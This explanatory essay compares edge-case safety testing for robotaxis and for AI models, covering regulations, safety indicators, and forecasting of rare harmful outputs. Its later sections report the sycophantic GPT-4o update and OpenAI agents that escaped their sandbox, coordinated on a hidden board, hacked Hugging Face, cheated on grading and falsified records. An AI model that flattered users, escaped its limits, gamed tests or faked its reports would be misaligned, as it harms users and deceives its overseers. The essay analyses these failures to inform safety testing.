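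EU law limits exposure directly by capping registrations of driverless vehicles. Since 2022, a small-series exemption has allowed at most 1,500 of each vehicle type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that crosses their path. This is a sensible place to start, because low speeds make stopping easier and crashes less severe.

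The cap also limits how fast a manufacturer can gather evidence. The European Commission suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that target would take 30 million hours without a death. If a company registered 1,500 cars at the start of each year and each drove ten hours a day, it would take almost three years to reach that total. Approval before then has to be based mainly on other evidence.

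### Indicators that should halt an expansion

UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it is tied to may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Injuries are usually too rare to give an early warning. Suppose a fleet brakes hard for pedestrians ten times a week on average, and the company sets an alarm for any week with 17 or more of these events. If nothing has changed, random variation will trigger the alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate doubles, the alarm will go off in 78% of weeks. If the same fleet injures a pedestrian once every two years, the company may need several years to notice if that rate doubled.

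A frequent event such as hard braking is a useful warning only if it is connected to harm. Hard braking may increase because the cars have moved to a busier district, or because engineers have made them more cautious. The company should check whether the places and software releases with more hard braking also have more crashes. It also needs to measure events per opportunity, such as illegal passings per thousand school-bus encounters.

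The thresholds below are illustrative. A company would need to choose its own and agree on the response before release.

| Indicator | Claim in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A car passes a stopped school bus after a fix | The fix works | Avoid school routes at pick-up and drop-off times |
| Cars depart from the blocked-lane policy in over 2% of cases | The cars follow the policy consistently | Require remote confirmation and investigate |
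| New types rise from 12% to 30% of surprises | The log represents this city | Stop adding cars and areas |
| Requests for help wait over 30 seconds on average | Remote staff can handle a surge | Clear cars from the road while they can still move |
| A car hits a person and moves before anyone checks | The car stays still after a collision | Suspend the service |

Some of these need only one event. If a car drags someone, waiting for a statistically significant number of repeats would be indefensible.

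Whoever can halt the service should not have a bonus that depends on expanding it. Raw reports also need to reach someone outside the operations team, because staff may misjudge an event. Cruise's staff, for example, first classified the dragging crash as minor.

### What regulators require

A manufacturer whose duty was limited to reasonably foreseeable cases could benefit from searching less thoroughly. Each of the main regulatory systems either requires something beyond that limit or does not use it.

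| Rules | Status | Role of "reasonably foreseeable" | Main demand beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN ADS rules | Adopted June 2026; Regulation No. 185 not yet in force | Authorities check that scenarios cover such conditions | No unreasonable residual risk; monitoring in service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended March 2026 | The system must handle all such critical scenarios in its ODD | No more overall risk than comparable manual driving |
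| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024; full framework expected by late 2027 | Not part of the legal definition of safe travel | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers |
| US federal law | No ADS safety rule as of May 2026; recalls and crash reporting apply | Not a general limit on recalls | Fix defects that pose an unreasonable risk |

**The UN rules** come in two versions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into law. Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless enough countries object.

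AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle-security company, describes the duty as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. "Preventable" narrows the duty, because a foreseeable crash may still be unavoidable. But the manufacturer's safety case must also address risks outside that description. It has to show that any residual risk is below an "unreasonable" level, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The draft regulation gives no number for that level, so much depends on the assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that guidance for assessors was still in draft when the rules were adopted.

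The EU rules associate edge cases with an "exceptionally low probability", but they also require the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios. An event such as a manhole explosion in New York can therefore be both very rare and foreseeable. Manufacturers should also test plausible values that are not yet in any database.

Some of the criteria are precise. When a car travelling 30 km/h slower cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if more than 0.94 seconds remain before impact and the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The calculation assumes that the system begins emergency braking within 0.1 seconds, which no human could do. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, the system must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

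For disputed cases, the regulation forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics or prioritising the car's occupants over people outside it, but it does not specify how long a car should wait behind a parked truck.

Manufacturers must also show that their system is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison covers nearly unpredictable cases, because a death counts whether or not anyone foresaw how it would happen. The scenario comparison identifies systems that are safe on average but riskier than manual driving in a particular scenario.

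The EU's rule on what a car must do after a crash is less reassuring. The car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, but it may resume normal driving after its own self-checks, without a person's confirmation. This rule would not clearly forbid a car from pulling over with someone underneath, as a Cruise car did, though the general ban on unreasonable risk might.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft contains ten principles and the consultation closed on 9 September. A summary of a minister's letter in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses,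 Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a standard equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this unambitious for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and others feared that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits. The department sided with these objectors, noting that careful and competent drivers are already better than average.

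The Department for Transport also argues that road safety will improve overall if vehicles show careful and competent behaviour in the authorisation tests. This is plausible for foreseeable cases, but examiners cannot stage a case that nobody has identified. The Act's yearly review of the whole fleet is essential because it can reveal harm that the tests missed.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech found no federal ADS safety rule in force in May 2026, though states such as California issue their own permits. Federal law requires a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect to report it and provide a remedy. Cruise's recall did not depend on whether anyone could have predicted the dragging. The recall system handles unforeseen defects well, but it generally acts after the cars are on the road.

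NHTSA has also required companies to report ADS crashes since 2021. That requirement doesn't cover a robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. EU manufacturers have to report a wider range of events, including emergency manoeuvres that prevented a collision.

### How an incident reaches other companies

An incident makes a case foreseeable for other companies only once they can find out what happened. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. A competitor that relied on those reports might have added a test in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, but ended the test at the impact.

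Accurate reports can also fail to help. They may give the place and the injuries but omit what the software detected, since companies treat recordings and designs as trade secrets. Lawyers may worry that a shared report of a near miss will become evidence in court. A competitor may correctly decide that the fault could not occur in its own software, but overlook that its vehicles could face the same situation. For example, the conflict between two driving rules in Waymo's software may be unique to Waymo, but every robotaxi in an American city has to wait for school buses.

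If a manufacturer modifies its system to fix a significant new risk, the EU requires it to report any previously unanticipated scenarios within a month. The report goes to the authorities and the European Commission. The reporting provisions do not require anyone to share it with other manufacturers, so regulators may know that a case has become foreseeable while most engineers do not.

American aviation has a better arrangement for near misses, a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. It removes identifying details and publishes safety lessons. An equivalent for robotaxis could release each new case as a scenario for other companies to run, without naming the company it came from. If regulators also set a deadline for testing the scenario, no company could call the case unpredictable after that date.

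### Whether public roads may be used to find the rest

Supporters of road testing argue that some of the remaining cases can be found only on public roads. Delay can also lead to deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. At Waymo's published rates, cars driving four million miles a week would have about two crashes a year involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 44 for human drivers over the same distance. Society also lets teenagers learn to drive on public roads, although they will make mistakes there.

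Opponents reply that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part. The people a robotaxi injures may not be the people it would have saved, and road workers could face more danger even if the average risk falls. The comparison with teenagers is also weak, because a learner's mistake usually involves one car, while a bad software release can put the same mistake in thousands of cars.

The argument that deployment will save lives is strongest for a company that already has a good safety record. A new company has only a forecast, so it has less justification for exposing the public to risk and should start with fewer cars and closer supervision.

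Testing on public roads is a defensible way to look for nearly unpredictable cases, but not for cases a competent team could have listed beforehand. The NTSB found that Uber's software in the 2018 crash made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could have anticipated such crossings without testing on public roads.

It is impossible to get consent from every person on a public street, but the public can have a say in the conditions of deployment. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must consult groups that represent road users, businesses and the cause of road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the safety principles. This gives people who never ride in robotaxis some influence over the risk that robotaxis pose to them.

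## The three categories in language models and AI agents

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt or query. An AI agent uses such a model to take actions, such as running programs or searching the web. Neither has a fixed ODD. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but a chatbot's users can type anything in any language, and some try to make it misbehave.

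The two sorting questions still apply, because they depend only on whether a competent team could have named the type of case and stated the right action. A classification still needs a date, but it is harder to tie to a place because people worldwide use the same model.

### Requests for dangerous chemicals

A request for instructions to make a poisonous gas is a foreseeable case because any competent team would list it, and developers broadly agree that the model should not help. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that can block a release of ChatGPT mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. For its most capable models, OpenAI also uses red teaming, in which people attack the model to find weaknesses.

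*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested models from Anthropic with requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests about each substance.

Even this case is harder to test than an autonomous vehicle's response to a school bus. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 999 times and useful instructions once. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will always refuse that prompt.

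Marking the answers is also difficult. A check for one exact harmful sentence misses the same instructions when they are worded differently. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. This catches rewordings, but it could also count an answer as harmful when it names an ingredient only to warn against it.

### Requests for personal advice

Suppose a user has quarrelled with a sister, wants to stop speaking to her, and asks ChatGPT to write a message telling her so. One counsellor might want the model to write it, because the user is an adult who has made a decision, while another might want it to first ask what happened. This type of request is judgement-defying because informed people disagree about the right answer, even though a team can easily name it.

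OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

The company's process for shaping and grading answers has four main parts:

1. A public document called the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.
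2. People and existing models write ideal answers, and the new model learns from them.
3. The new model answers more prompts. Reward signals score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. Before release, experts talk to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which rely partly on judgement and taste. A small group of users also tries it, and the company studies their ratings and how they use it.

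The reward signals work like the weighted scores that some engineers use for driving rules. Suppose an answer that takes the user's side scores 6 for agreement with the Model Spec and 9 for popularity, while a franker answer scores 8 and 5. If popularity has a weight of $w$ and the Model Spec has the rest, the agreeable answer wins when:

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 8(1-w) + 5w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

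In this example, the model's answer to a disputed question depends on a number that an engineer chose. OpenAI's account does not give its actual weights or report how often its experts disagree.

Testers can still check consistency without settling the dispute. They can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each sister's side. If the model tells each sister that she is entirely right, it has a fault.

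### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI, the update's automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to trust the users' response over the experts' doubts.

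By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI initially said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, much as raising $w$ above a third changes the answer about the sister.

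The result surprised its makers, but it was a foreseeable case that the tests missed rather than a nearly unpredictable one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Staff had also been discussing the risk for some time. A competent team could therefore have named this type of case and stated the right behaviour. The combination of training changes was hard to predict, but testing for sycophancy would not have required predicting it.

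The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test. People often like flattery, so a trial that measures how much they like the answers may give flattering answers high scores instead of flagging them as faulty. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a ChatGPT user who blames the product for a mental health crisis alleges that the harm resulted from design choices and was not "an unforeseen edge case".

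### The break-in at Hugging Face

A stronger candidate for the nearly unpredictable category came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

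OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and identifies seemingly impossible tasks as one cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

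*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also says such models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are compatible because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing exactly how it will happen, as in the House of Lords case about the paraffin lamp.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

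Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' capability.

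Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. These incidents may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but they do not show that the attack was unforeseeable, since a problem that many companies share is, if anything, easier to foresee.

OpenAI also had its own warnings. Axios reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

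By June 2026, a competent team could have listed "an agent escapes its test environment to cheat" as an edge case. A joint attack organised by hundreds of agents was much harder to predict. One of the outside investigators wrote about it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence. But the right response to any such escape was to stop the run and close the gap, whatever the agents might have done next. California therefore has the better argument about whether this type of case was foreseeable, although a court still has to decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

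*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the others. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 80 were the same type of failure, and other developers cannot add the new types to their tests.

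### Why small tests miss rare failures

Even when a team has named a failure, it may be too rare to show up in testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in 10 million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 independent test queries is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

The model will almost certainly pass. If it then answers 100 million queries a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers a day.

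By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, testers would need 30 million answers without a failure. The chatbot would give that many answers in about seven hours of public use, but by then any failures would have reached the public. The heavy tail makes this worse, because a model may have many types of failure that are each this rare.

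### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to cause a failure. They call this the query's elicitation probability, $p$. A query that produces harmful instructions in 2 of 1,000 answers has a $p$ of about 0.2%, even if its first answer was a refusal.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get the same dangerous information.
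2. Estimate $p$ for each query. Testers can ask the model the same thing many times and count the harmful answers. If they have access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, they can instead calculate its chance of writing a particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi$, which spreads out the very small values:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

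4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, and $a$ and $b$ are the constants that fit best:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

5. Extend the line to a larger number of queries, $n$. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ gives the score that about one query in $n$ will exceed, and the last formula turns it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

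The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds.

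| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the model would almost always refuse even the worst one. The forecast is that, among 100,000 similar queries, one will probably succeed about a tenth of the time.

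The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test results. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had odds of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would give odds of about 1 in 90 for the worst of 100,000 queries. Fitting the line to ten queries reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

Many low-risk queries can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues use the extended line to estimate this total risk as well.

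### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating large sets of queries, forecasting from a small part of each set and comparing the forecasts with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the test sizes for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

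Most of these misuse experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested whether different system prompts would make a model choose harmful actions in multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, when no system prompt in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when developers most need a forecast.

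The method assumes that the queries in the small test resemble those the model will receive later, and that the ten worst are extreme enough for the straight line to hold. The experiments extended forecasts by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million real ones would require a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but did not test this, because checking the answer would have cost too much.

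The method also requires someone to define the behaviour before testing begins. It could have estimated how often GPT-4o would flatter people only if OpenAI had first written a test for flattery. It is therefore useful for foreseeable cases, but it cannot reveal a type of failure that nobody has defined.

### Differences from testing cars

Some chatbot users look for failures and repeat whatever works, whereas most people on a road are not trying to make a robotaxi crash. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. If they then share the prompt, a failure that is extremely rare in ordinary use can become common within hours, which no forecast based on earlier queries would predict. Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments cover only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

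A language model may also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reasoned at length about how their work would be graded. OpenAI reports that most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly thought the grader would also check their method. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated.

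These agents' tasks were obviously tests, so the incident is weaker evidence that models can recognise a test disguised as ordinary use. Developers should still make safety tests look like real requests, compare the results with samples of real use, and keep the records where agents cannot alter them.

A car that cannot continue can usually seek a minimal risk condition by stopping. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to refuse. Refusal is a good response to a request for poison, but it may leave someone who asks about suicide without help. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them unusable.

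Agents may also fail to stop when they should. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky methods. Developers can test for this by mixing impossible tasks with ordinary ones. The agent passes if it stays within its limits and reports that it is stuck. The scoring has to reward that report, because an agent that gets nothing for giving up has an incentive to keep trying.

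Developers can also change a chatbot faster than a robotaxi company usually changes its cars. Waymo took nearly two weeks to install its first school-bus fix, while OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in one night. But the faulty update had also reached ChatGPT's users quickly, over two days.

GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and each could combine many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers may not be typical users, and they may like flattery too, so the company also needs to test the final combined model specifically for sycophancy before each release.
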